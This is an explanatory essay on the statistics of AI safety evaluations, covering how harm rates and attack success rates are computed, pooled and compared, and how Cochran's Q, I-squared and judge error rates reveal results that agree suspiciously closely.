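# When pooled AI safety evaluation results agree too well to be trusted

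## What a harm rate is and what pooling does to it

AI safety evaluations test how often an AI system does something harmful. Most report a harm rate, which is the share of test cases in which a judge found the system's behaviour harmful. Developers publish harm rates when they release a model, auditors and regulators cite them, and several organisations now average the results of different tests into a single safety score. Statisticians call this pooling. A pooled figure looks most convincing when the separate results agree, but results can also agree for poor reasons, such as when the tests share material or somebody has published only the results that matched.

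Six evaluations of one model, each with 200 test cases, might produce harm rates of 19, 19.5, 20, 20, 20.5 and 21%. Whether this agreement should make us more confident that the model's harm rate is about 20% depends on how far apart we should expect the six rates to be, which depends on how a harm rate arises.

### From test cases to a percentage

An evaluation starts with test cases, usually prompts that invite bad behaviour. The model responds to each one, and a judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether the response counts as harmful. If the judge gives a score on a scale, a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. A counting rule then turns the yes-or-no answers into a percentage. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes this process for AILuminate, the industry consortium's safety test. A set of evaluator models marks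 which responses violate a written standard, and the percentage of violations determines a grade from Poor to Excellent. The official English test draws on 12,000 private prompts in twelve hazard categories, and MLCommons publishes a grade for each category and an overall grade.

Each step involves choices, which together form the evaluation's operationalization, the recipe that turns an idea like "harmful" into a number. The effect of these choices is easiest to see with thresholds. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its failures, and found that 66 reported an attack success rate, which is a harm rate under deliberate attack. They then used a model judge to score one fixed set of responses from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a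 rate of 4.6%, while counting only the 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

Counting rules affect a harm rate less visibly. AIR-Bench 2024 is a benchmark with prompts based on government regulations and company policies. Its judge gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for harmful compliance. The headline figure is the percentage of responses that score 1, so an ambiguous response counts the same as a harmful one. Giving ambiguous responses half credit would be just as defensible and would produce a different figure.

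That description of AIR-Bench comes from Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only predefined, known risks, such as toxic language or a fixed list of attack prompts. They also found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity. Six benchmarks that all test the same known risks can therefore agree perfectly and still miss a failure outside those risks. Two models can also share a harm rate of 20% when one's harmful responses are mildly bad advice and the other's are working instructions for a weapon.

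### How far a rate should stray by chance

Even a perfectly designed evaluation would give a slightly different answer with a fresh set of test cases. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error. For a harm rate p from n independent test cases it is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With p = 0.20 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.16/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. Roughly two thirds of repeat evaluations should fall within 2.8 points of the true rate. If six such evaluations all had a true rate of 20%, their results would on average span about 7 points from lowest to highest, whereas the six in the example span 2.

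The formula applies when each run uses fresh test cases. Results vary less when the same 200 prompts are run again, because only the model's own randomness (and the judge's, if it has any) can change them. Fixed test sets are the norm, and Yu and colleagues count 89% of their benchmarks as using them.

Some published harm rates come with proper confidence intervals, mostly in medicine. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* put 61 patient questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots and had clinicians rate the answers. ChatGPT had the lowest rate of unsafe or potentially unsafe answers, at 4 of 61, or 6.6% (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.7%). Doubao had the highest, at 14.8%. With 61 questions and a rate near 10%, the standard error is about 3.8 points, so the eight-point gap between the best and worst of the five is about what chance alone would produce.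 The paper rightly notes that the failure to detect a difference is not evidence of equal safety. According to Yu and colleagues, AI safety benchmarks typically report a percentage without a confidence interval.

### Two models of pooling

The standard way to combine several rates is inverse-variance pooling. It weights each result by one divided by its squared standard error, so precise results count for more. At the same harm rate, an evaluation with 800 test cases gets four times the weight of one with 200. The six evaluations have nearly equal weights, and their pooled estimate is 20%. Its standard error falls to about 1.2 points, the same as for a single test with 1,200 cases, and the 95% interval runs from 17.7% to 22.3%.

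The standard error of a harm rate shrinks as the rate approaches zero. Unless the analyst corrects for this, an evaluation that finds 2% harm gets about eight times the weight of an equally large one that finds 20%. A lenient judge can therefore increase an evaluation's weight in the pooled rate just by finding less harm.

The interval from 17.7 to 22.3% also depends on all six evaluations estimating the same true rate. This is the common-rate model, which statisticians usually call "fixed-effect". In the varying-rate, or "random-effects", model, each evaluation has its own true rate, and these rates scatter around an average with a standard deviation called tau. Each evaluation's weight is then one divided by the sum of its squared standard error and tau squared. A large tau makes the weights more equal, because a very large test of one unusual kind should no longer dominate the average,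 and it widens the interval. If tau were 5 percentage points in the example, the interval would be about 15.4 to 24.6%.

*Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* gives an idea of how much the choice between a common-rate and a varying-rate model can matter. It pooled 39 studies of exam accuracy, where "correct" is far easier to define than "harmful". The common-rate model gave 64.9% correct, with an interval from 64.1 to 65.6%. The varying-rate model gave a similar estimate, 63.7%, but its interval was more than four times as wide, from 60.3 to 67.1%. The range for a new study of the same kind was wider still, from about 30 to 92%.

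The varying-rate model does not correct for the suspiciously close agreement among the six evaluations. The common methods for estimating tau compare the observed spread with the spread expected from chance, attribute any excess to real differences, and set tau to zero if there is no excess. Here the observed spread is much smaller than chance would produce, so tau is estimated as zero, just as it would be if the spread matched chance, and both models give the same narrow interval.

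### Pooling in practice

Much of the pooling that readers of safety results meet is cruder than this. Somebody takes a plain average and publishes it as a score. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, reprints four composite scores of this sort. One of them, Stanford's HELM Safety, is the mean of five tests on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. Model judges score four of the tests. The fifth, BBQ, is a set of questions about social bias with right and wrong answers. Three of the models in the index's table show what the average can hide:

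| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM 5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (resistance to attack) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (plainly dangerous requests) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| AnthropicRedTeam (hostile conversations) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| XSTest (refusing harm without refusing harmless requests) | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Reported average | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

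The averages for DeepSeek and GLM differ by only 0.01, but their scores on BBQ and XSTest differ by about half the scale, in opposite directions. Gemini's average is given as 0.87, although the mean of its five scores is 0.70. Leaving out its score of zero gives 0.87. Presumably somebody treated the zero as a missing result, which may well be right, but readers can't tell that from the average.

The index also reprints a risk score from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that the score averages six tests on a 0–100 scale where lower is safer. The tests cover help with dangerous virology, resistance to attack, overconfidence on hard academic questions, lying under pressure, deception in text games and harmful actions in text adventures. They measure six different quantities, only some of which are harm rates in any ordinary sense.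 Alibaba's Qwen model has no result on the attack test, so its average of 56.3 is based on five tests. DeepSeek's average of 60.2 is based on all six and looks worse. On the five tests that both models took, DeepSeek averages 54.1, which is better than Qwen's score.

Other composites average over kinds of harm. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 models with 25 prompts in each of ten risk domains. Overall safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, but scores differed far more between domains than between models. The average model responded safely to 95.7% of the misinformation prompts and 24.3% of those on privacy and impersonation. A model's overall score therefore depends a good deal on how many high-scoring and low-scoring domains the evaluator included.

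Summaries that combine results across studies have the further problem that the studies' methods differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) scores ten models on seven indicators drawn from model cards, company safety reports and independent benchmarks, and 13 of the 70 values are estimates. It puts all the values on a common scale but notes that this does not make the underlying protocols equivalent. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four sub-scores for each of twelve models. Two of the sub-scores correlate at 0.996, so the composite in effect counts the attack success rate twice. The paper acknowledges this and presents the composite as descriptive only.

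Leaderboard results can also bunch together because scores near the maximum have little room to differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and suggests that the tests may no longer be fine enough to tell them apart. Close scores in that range are therefore weak evidence of anything.

### Two ways to agree too well

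There are two standards for how much a set of harm rates should differ, and a set can meet one but fail the other.

Sampling error alone sets a minimum for the spread we should expect between the evaluations' results. We can calculate it from the harm rates and the numbers of test cases, without any judgment about methods. Even if all six evaluations had identical designs and differed only in their test cases, we would expect a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Their actual standard deviation is about 0.7 points, a quarter of that.

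Now suppose the six teams had reported 16, 18, 19, 20, 23 and 24%. The standard deviation is 3.0 points, almost exactly what chance predicts. That is unsurprising if the teams used the same kind of prompts and the same judge, but it needs explaining if their prompts, judges and thresholds differed, because those differences should have pushed the rates further apart than chance alone does.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran five benchmarks on the same 13 open models. All five draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers, yet average unsafe scores ran from 0.20 on JailbreakBench to 0.97 on ForbiddenQuestions, whose judge treats almost any answer as unsafe. Another benchmark, StrongREJECT, gave 0.21, but its near-match with JailbreakBench was probably an accident of prompts and scoring that offset each other.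 When both scoring methods judged the same responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, JailbreakBench's gave about 0.12 and StrongREJECT's about 0.45. A reader who saw only the 0.20 and 0.21 would think they confirmed each other.

Changing the topic can also change the harm rate substantially. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* covered the same five chatbots as the vaginosis comparison and found unsafe rates from 9% for Gemini to 38% for DeepSeek, whose rate in the vaginosis comparison was 11.5%. Raters and model versions may have differed too, so nobody should expect two such evaluations to match within a few percentage points.

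This standard is harder to apply than sampling error. No formula gives the spread that a new judge or a new topic should add, and one sensible analyst could put it at 5 points and another at 15. Six runs of the same prompts through the same judge may also well differ by less than 2.8 points without anything being wrong, though they would hardly count as six separate evaluations.

No published study that pools AI harm rates appears to have tested for excess agreement by either standard. Meta-analysts routinely check for the opposite problem, too much spread. The dental meta-analysis, for example, attributes 91.5% of its variation to real differences between studies. Even the simpler check would take extra work for the composite scores in the *AI Safety Index*, because its tables give no standard errors.

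## Testing whether results vary less than chance allows

The six opening evaluations varied about a quarter as much as sampling error predicts. We can calculate how unlikely that is with Cochran's Q, a measure of spread used in meta-analysis, because we know how it is distributed when results differ only by chance.

### Cochran's Q

To calculate Q, take each evaluation's distance from the pooled estimate, square it, divide it by the squared standard error, and add up the results:

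Q = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² / SEᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the harm rate in evaluation i, SEᵢ is its standard error, and p̄ is the pooled estimate.

The six opening evaluations (set A) had rates of 19, 19.5, 20, 20, 20.5 and 21%, with 200 test cases each and a pooled estimate of 20%. Their distances from 20% are 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 points, and the squares of these distances add up to 2.5. Each standard error is about 2.83 points, which squares to 8. Q is therefore 2.5/8, or about 0.31.

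If k evaluations differ only by sampling error, Q should average k − 1, which is 5 for set A. The average is k − 1 rather than k because the pooled estimate comes from the same results, so it lies a little closer to them than the true rate does. Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of k − 1 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With 5 degrees of freedom, 95% of values lie between about 0.8 and 12.8.

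If all six evaluations had the same true rate and used fresh, independent test cases, the probability of a value of 0.31 or less would be about 0.003, so we would see agreement this close about once in 380 sets. This is the left-tail probability, the area at the low end of the distribution. The usual heterogeneity test uses the area at the high end.

The other set from the previous section, with rates of 16, 18, 19, 20, 23 and 24%, has a Q of 5.75. About two thirds of sets that differ only by chance would have a lower Q, so by this standard the set is not unusual. The agreement among six models in a medical red-teaming study is also ordinary, with a chi-squared of 4.90 on 5 degrees of freedom.

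### Why the usual report shows nothing

Few readers of a meta-analysis look at Q itself. They look at I-squared, which rescales it:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

The numerator is how far Q exceeds the average expected from chance alone, so I-squared estimates the share of the variation among results that comes from heterogeneity. If Q is 10 with six evaluations, I-squared is 50%.

When Q is below its chance average, the I-squared formula gives a negative number. For set A it gives (0.31 − 5)/0.31, or about −1500%. A share of variation can't be negative, so by convention meta-analysts replace negative values with zero, and the published figure for set A would be 0%. The red-teaming study's Q of 4.90 gives a raw I-squared of −2%, which would also be published as 0%. The usual report therefore doesn't distinguish the red-teaming study's entirely ordinary result from set A's, which should happen about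 once in 380 times.

Von Hippel (2014), in *Estimates of heterogeneity (I2) can be biased in small meta-analyses*, points out that when studies differ only by chance, the raw I-squared is negative more than half the time. With six evaluations, it is negative 58% of the time. An I-squared of 0% is therefore the most likely result for an ordinary set of evaluations and is not suspicious in itself.

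Rounding negative I-squared values to zero hides sets of results that agree too well. It also makes the average published I-squared too high when there is no heterogeneity, so ordinary sets look slightly inconsistent. Von Hippel calculates that this average is about 12% with seven studies and still 6% with 50.

This is easy to fix, because anyone who publishes I-squared has already calculated Q and can publish it with its degrees of freedom and left-tail probability. Another option is to publish Q divided by its degrees of freedom, which needs no rounding. This ratio should be around 1 under pure chance, and it is 0.06 for set A.

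### I-squared does not measure how far apart the rates are

Set B has six other evaluations, also with 200 test cases each, and their harm rates are 10, 15, 20, 20, 25 and 30%. The squared distances from 20% add up to 250, so Q is 250/8, or 31.25. Chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in 100,000 sets. I-squared is 84%.

(This calculation uses the standard error at the pooled rate for all six. If each evaluation's own rate determines its standard error, the low rates get extra weight, the pooled estimate falls to 18.2% and Q rises to 35.6. For set A the choice makes no visible difference.)

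Now suppose that the six rates stay exactly the same and only the number of test cases changes:

| Test cases per evaluation | Q | Raw I-squared | Published I-squared | Estimated tau (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.1 | −60% | 0% | 0 |
| 40 | 6.25 | 20% | 20% | 3.2 |
| 200 | 31.25 | 84% | 84% | 6.5 |
| 2,000 | 312.5 | 98% | 98% | 7.0 |

I-squared measures how inconsistent the results are relative to their sampling error, so it ranges from 0 to 98% even though the highest rate is three times the lowest in every row. With 20 test cases per evaluation, chance alone could easily spread the results from 10 to 30%. Chance could not produce that spread with 2,000 test cases each, so nearly all the variation must be real. Tau, which is in percentage points, settles near 7 once the evaluations are reasonably large.

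Yang, Lin and Tong (2021), in *IQ*, use a similar example to criticize I-squared. They take three populations with true means of −3, 0 and 3, and a standard deviation of 10 among individuals in each. The theoretical value that I-squared is meant to estimate is 19.4% with 4 people per study, 70.6% with 40 and 96% with 400. By the usual rules of thumb, the heterogeneity would go from unimportant to substantial to considerable, although the populations never change. They conclude that the statistic was wrongly defined from the start. They propose a replacement that compares the differences between studies with the variation among individuals, and in this example it is 5.7% at every sample size.

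That solves the sample-size problem, but it would not help much with harm rates. Each test case is either harmful or not, so individual cases vary widely around any average. The same ratio for set B would be about 3%, which seems negligible for evaluations with rates of 10 to 30%.

Higgins, one of the inventors of I-squared, has a milder view. In *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, he and López-López (2026) agree that people often misread the index as the absolute amount of heterogeneity, but defend it as a measure of inconsistency. It is meant to depend on sample size in this role, because it roughly reflects how little the studies' confidence intervals overlap, and larger studies have narrower intervals. The two recommend tau for the absolute amount of heterogeneity, ideally with a prediction interval. They also warn against the popular labels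 of low, moderate and high for 25, 50 and 75%, which were a tentative suggestion for randomised trials.

Methodologists on both sides seem to agree that I-squared alone does not show how far apart the rates are. For example, *Basics of meta-analysis* (2017) notes that a reader cannot tell from an I-squared of 50% whether the effects range from 40 to 60 or from 10 to 90.

The warning matters especially for harm rates, which are more like prevalence figures in medicine than treatment effects. Higgins and López-López cite an overview of 134 meta-analyses of prevalence in which the median I-squared was 96.9%. Prevalence studies are often so large that even trivial differences between them exceed sampling error. The 91.5% in the dental meta-analysis is therefore unremarkable, and large safety benchmarks are likely to produce similar figures.

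Judging whether harm rates agree too closely requires the sample sizes as well as the rates. If set A's evaluations had 2,000 test cases each and the same six rates, Q would be 3.1 and the left-tail probability about 0.32, so a two-point range that is suspicious with 200 cases would be ordinary.

### The left-tail test in 11,803 meta-analyses

Ioannidis, Trikalinos and Zintzaras (2006) proposed routine checks for what they called extreme between-study homogeneity. They calculate Q as in the ordinary test but use the left tail of its distribution. They set the threshold at a probability of 0.01, stricter than the usual 0.05 or 0.10, to limit false alarms.

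They also developed a Monte Carlo version of the test, which doesn't rely on the chi-squared approximation. A computer generates many artificial sets of studies in which results vary only by chance, and calculates Q for each set. The analyst then counts how often the studies in an artificial set agree at least as closely as the real ones. This would be easy to do for harm rates. A program would simulate six evaluations of 200 cases each, all with a true harm rate of 20%, repeat this perhaps 100,000 times, and record how often Q was 0.31 or lower.

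Ioannidis and colleagues applied the chi-squared version to 11,803 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews. They found 143, or 1.21%, with a left-tail probability below 0.01. If chance were the only source of variation in all of them, we would expect about 118, or 1%, which is only 25 fewer than they found.

The number below 0.10 was 1,004 (8.50%), fewer than the 1,180 expected by chance, probably because many of the meta-analyses contained real heterogeneity, which raises Q and moves it out of the left tail. The 118 expected by chance at the stricter threshold is therefore probably a little too high. If the same 15% shortfall applied there, chance would account for about 100 of the 143, so most of the meta-analyses that failed the test probably still did so by coincidence.

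The chance that something is wrong also depends on how often something is wrong in sets of this kind, so a left-tail probability of 0.003 does not mean a 99.7% chance of a problem. Such problems seem to be rare in the Cochrane Library. They may be more common among AI safety evaluations, which share far more material than clinical trials do, but there is no comparable count.

Ioannidis and colleagues also looked at individual cases and found several possible causes besides chance. One was the chi-squared approximation, which sometimes gave a lower probability than the Monte Carlo test did. Another was the choice of effect measure, since the same studies can agree more closely on one scale than on another. For example, an analyst who converts harm rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of harmful to harmless responses, gets a Q of about 29.7 for Set B. This is a small change, but the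 difference can be larger when rates are close to zero.

Correlated data were a third cause. Evaluations that reuse each other's prompts, for example, have correlated sampling errors, so their results differ less than the formula predicts.

They also mention stratification by strong predictors of the outcome, an innocent cause that is likely in safety testing. Suppose every evaluation contains 160 ordinary prompts, of which 2.5% produce harm, and 40 attack prompts, of which 90% do. The overall harm rate is 20%. The usual standard error of 2.8 points assumes that the number of attack prompts could also vary by chance, but the designers have fixed it at 40, so the true standard error is only 1.4 points. Q would then average about 1.2 instead of 5, and a set as close as set A would be unremarkable, turning up about 7% of the time.

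Many safety tests, including Contreras's evaluation, use a fixed number of prompts per domain. Analysts should recalculate the standard errors by domain before drawing conclusions from a low Q.

The last causes on the list are bias and possible fraud. A low Q can be a reason to ask for the raw responses, but no one can tell from it which cause is responsible.

### Where the test is weak

Most collections of safety evaluations are small, and the left-tail test needs more results than one might expect. With six evaluations, Q must be below 0.55 to be significant at the 0.01 level, which means the observed standard deviation must be less than a third of what chance predicts. With three evaluations, it must be less than a tenth. With twenty, it can be just under two thirds.

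Suppose a shared fault made evaluations vary half as much as they should. A set of six would cross the threshold only about 18% of the time, compared with about 95% for a set of twenty. An ordinary left-tail probability for three or four evaluations is therefore almost no evidence that they are independent.

The test does not work with only two evaluations. If each has 200 test cases, the smallest nonzero difference between their harm rates is half a percentage point, which is already too large to give a Q below the threshold. Only identical rates could do so. But two independent evaluations with a true rate of 20% will produce identical results about 5% of the time, so the test gives false alarms about 5% of the time instead of the intended 1%.

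I-squared is just as unreliable in small sets. Ioannidis, Patsopoulos and Evangelou (2007), in *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses*, calculated confidence intervals for it in 1,011 Cochrane meta-analyses with at least four studies each. In the 373 meta-analyses where I-squared was 0%, the upper limit of the interval was always above 33%, and in 81% of them it was at least 50%. An estimate of zero was therefore nearly always compatible with a good deal of real disagreement between studies.

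One of their examples shows how this can mislead. A review of corticosteroids for Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the arteries of the heart, found an I-squared of 59%. Removing the two studies that differed most lowered I-squared to 0%, with a confidence interval from 0 to 56%, and the reviewers concluded that the drugs consistently halve the risk of coronary aneurysms. The two largest randomised trials on the subject, published later, disagreed with each other. One found no effect on the size of the coronary arteries, and the other found an 80% reduction in abnormalities.

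The method of calculation can also change I-squared. Higgins and López-López reanalysed 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis using different standard ways of estimating the variation within and between studies. I-squared ranged from 47.4% to 94.2%, and the usual method gives 92.1%.

### Harm rates near 0 or 100%

The chi-squared approximation works well when each evaluation has a fair number of both harmful and harmless responses. Safety evaluations of recent models often have too few harmful ones. If a model's harm rate is 0.5%, for example, a test with 200 cases will produce one harmful response on average.

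Suppose six such evaluations each find exactly one harmful response. Q is then zero, and the chi-squared distribution assigns zero probability to agreement that perfect. But given six harmful responses among 1,200 cases, the true probability that each evaluation gets exactly one is about 1.6%, or once in 64 sets. That is unusual, but it isn't below the 0.01 threshold.

An evaluation that finds no harmful responses causes a different problem, because its estimated standard error is zero and the formula for Q then divides by zero. In *Investigating heterogeneity in meta-analysis of studies with rare events*, Böhning, Holling and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in studies that compare two groups, where Q is undefined if either group has no events. They propose two other statistics for testing whether the risk ratio is the same across studies.

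A common workaround is to add a small number, such as one half, to the counts. When most evaluations found zero or one harmful response, that addition can determine much of the result. A Monte Carlo test on the raw counts is safer because it uses the possible counts rather than a smooth curve that approximates them. The same applies to rates near 100%, where harmless responses are rare.

### Suspicion after the fact

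The probability of 0.003 for set A assumes that somebody chose these six evaluations before seeing their results. But people are more likely to test a set because they have already noticed that its results agree.

Suppose an analyst looks through 100 independent sets of six evaluations, perhaps for different models and kinds of harm, and tests only the set whose results agree most closely. If chance is the only source of variation, there is a 23% probability that at least one of the 100 sets agrees as closely as set A. If the analyst reports only that set, with its probability of 0.003, readers will underestimate how likely the search was to turn up such close agreement by chance.

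The problem is worse if the analyst can also choose which evaluations to include. Someone who starts with ten benchmarks and keeps the six with the closest harm rates will almost automatically get a low Q, and the chi-squared distribution no longer applies to it. Leaving out a benchmark as "not comparable" has the same effect if the analyst decides to do so after seeing the results.

The simplest protection is to fix the list of evaluations, the standard error formula and the threshold in advance. If it is too late for that, the analyst can calculate the left-tail probability for every available set and look at the results together, as Ioannidis and colleagues did with the Cochrane reviews. By chance, about one set in a hundred should fall below 0.01, so ten would need an explanation.

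Even a low Q that passes these checks is weak evidence about whether the pooled harm rate is wrong. In *The Random Analyst*, Biau (2026) studies a mathematical model in which several researchers each collect new data, try many analyses and report the highest result. Any single analysis chosen in advance would approach the true value as the data grew. Selecting the highest result pushes the reported results above the true value, and can do so by nearly the same amount for every researcher.

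How much the results agree depends on the kind of search. If each analysis consists of many yes-or-no choices, the variance of the reported results is about 36% of what it would be for analyses chosen in advance, and six such results would have an average Q of about 1.8. But Biau also constructs cases in which the search shifts the results while barely changing their spread, and others in which the results cluster tightly around the correct value. Low spread is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a wrong answer. A low Q shows that something has made the results vary less than the benchmark predicts, which can also happen when the estimates are sound and very precise.

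### When zero heterogeneity should worry us

Kontopantelis, Springate and Reeves (2013) argue in *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data* that an estimate of zero heterogeneity should be a cause for concern. In their experience, it instead reassures researchers and makes reviewers less critical.

They suspect that real differences between studies are usually present and that small meta-analyses fail to detect them, which is a different reason from the one that applies to set A. To test this, they simulated meta-analyses with known amounts of heterogeneity and recorded how often the standard method estimated it as zero. They compared these frequencies with those in 57,397 real meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library. Zeros were less common in the real data than in simulations with low or moderate heterogeneity, which suggests that the true differences are typically larger than that. More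 than half of the real meta-analyses had only two or three studies, too few to estimate heterogeneity accurately.

Their own results limit how much this matters. They reanalysed the data with a method that repeatedly resamples the studies and averages the estimates, which detects heterogeneity more often. Only 1 to 3% of the conclusions about statistical significance changed where the original method had found no heterogeneity, compared with about a fifth where the original authors had found it and ignored it. But the new method still missed a lot of heterogeneity in very small sets of studies, so 1 to 3% may be too low.

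For sets of that size, Kontopantelis and colleagues suggest assuming a moderate or large amount of heterogeneity and checking whether the conclusion survives. This makes sense for set A whatever caused its results to agree. With tau at 10 points, the 95% interval would be 11.7 to 28.3%. The upper limit was 22.3% with tau at zero and 24.6% with tau at 5 points, so a developer could claim an average harm rate below 25% under either of those assumptions, but not with tau at 10. No one can tell from six results that agree this closely which assumption is right.

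## How definitions, thresholds and counting rules set the rate

Experiments on evaluation methods can give a rough idea of how large tau is. Researchers keep the model fixed, and often its responses too, and change one part of the evaluation at a time. The harm rate usually moves by several percentage points and sometimes by dozens. Harm rates from evaluations that differ in the same ways should vary by similar amounts, unless something is making them agree.

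### What a harm rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat a figure such as a 20% harm rate as an estimate, not a property of the model, and ask what it estimates. The estimand is the exact quantity somebody wants to know, such as the share of a certain population of requests that would get a harmful response. The estimate is the figure the evaluation produces. Their paper concerns attack success rates, but they note that the argument extends to other evaluations.

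To define the estimand, an evaluator has to decide what counts as harm, which requests matter, and under what conditions the model receives them, including the number of tries. In practice, the evaluation uses a judge in place of the definition of harm and a list of prompts in place of the population of requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that we can meaningfully compare two rates if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities the rates are meant to measure are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one fails this condition, however many patients were in the trial. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to measure. Adding test cases doesn't help meet either condition, because it reduces only sampling error.

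A precise definition can still be useless. An evaluator could define a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that almost perfectly. Definitions in actual use also differ. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) notes that some judges check only whether a response is unsafe, while newer ones also check whether it is relevant and useful to the person who asked. A vague, useless answer to a dangerous question can therefore count as harmful under the first definition but not the second.

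Prompts labelled "harmful" can also include requests that a model is allowed to answer. An earlier study based ten such prompts about political activities on company usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several asked only whether the model was able to do something. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, but a high rate on such prompts may mostly show that a model answers ordinary questions.

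The form of a question also affects the measured score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as open questions. Safety scores were higher with the open form, by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Gringras used an automatic rule to read off the multiple-choice answers and a model to judge the open ones, so the gaps reflect the whole procedure and not just the form of the question.

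If six evaluations each estimate a different quantity, there is no particular reason for their true rates to be equal. Close agreement between them is therefore surprising and doesn't confirm any of the six.

### One try or many

Some evaluations give the model one chance to respond to each request and count the harmful responses. Others give it several chances and count the request as a failure if any response is harmful. Both report a percentage, often under the same name.

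Suppose each try has a probability p of producing harm and the tries are independent. The probability that one try is harmless is 1 − p, so the probability that all K tries are harmless is (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one harmful response is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

The rate climbs quickly as K grows:

| Harm rate on one try | At least once in 10 | At least once in 100 | At least once in 392 |
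|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison that gave one testing method a success rate of 89% and another 31%, and concluded that the first was more effective. The first method counted as succeeding on a request if any of up to 392 responses succeeded, while the second got only one response per request. The two rates measure different quantities, so comparing them can't show which method is better.

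The counting rule can also make rates agree. A model that is harmful on 20% of single tries and one that is harmful on 2.2% will both score about 20% if the safer model's evaluator counts any harmful result in ten tries. With many tries, nearly every model scores near 100%. In the last column of the table, models with one-try rates of 1% and 5% are less than two points apart.

The formula assumes that every request has the same p, which is rarely true. A model can have a one-try rate of 1% because every request has a 1% chance of going wrong, or because one request in a hundred always goes wrong and the rest never do. After 392 tries, the share of requests that have gone wrong at least once is 98% in the first case and still 1% in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this with 100 prompts and 49 tries. The one-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings for generating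 responses, but the rate for at least one success varied widely because some settings gave many more prompts a small chance of success.

The same name can refer to different metrics. "Top-1" sometimes means the share of requests for which at least one version of a prompt succeeded, and sometimes the success rate of the single best version. If two versions each succeed on a different 20% of the requests, the Top-1 rate is 40% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

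### How a judge's errors move the rate

Judges miss some harmful responses and flag some harmless ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that a judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

If the true harm rate is a, a share a of all responses is harmful and the judge flags TPR × a of them correctly. The remaining share, 1 − a, is harmless, and the judge flags FPR × (1 − a) of them by mistake. The evaluation reports the sum:

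expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

The reported rate therefore equals the true rate only if the judge is perfect or the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system, yet the expected rates are 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of A's harmful responses and 90% of B's, and wrongly flags 16% of A's harmless responses and 30% of B's. B would therefore look less safe than A only because the judge flags B's responses more readily.

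The same arithmetic can hide a real difference:

| | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 25% |
| TPR | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| FPR | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Correctly flagged, per 10,000 responses | 920 | 1,625 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 10,000 responses | 1,080 | 375 |
| Reported harm rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of responses judged correctly | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The true rate in evaluation 2 is two and a half times that in evaluation 1, but both report 20%. More than half of the responses that evaluation 1 counts as harmful are harmless. Checking the judges' overall accuracy would not raise the alarm, since the two figures are less than a point apart. Larger samples would only make both evaluations more confident in 20%. (An analyst who knows TPR and FPR can solve the equation for a and correct the rate.)

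More generally, judge errors pull measured rates closer together. The formula can be rewritten as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a, so the difference between two measured rates is the difference between the true rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. For a judge that catches 60% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 50% of harmless ones, that multiplier is 0.1. The measured rate would be 51% for a true rate of 10%, and 54% for a true rate of 40%. A judge that flagged responses at random would give every model the same rate.

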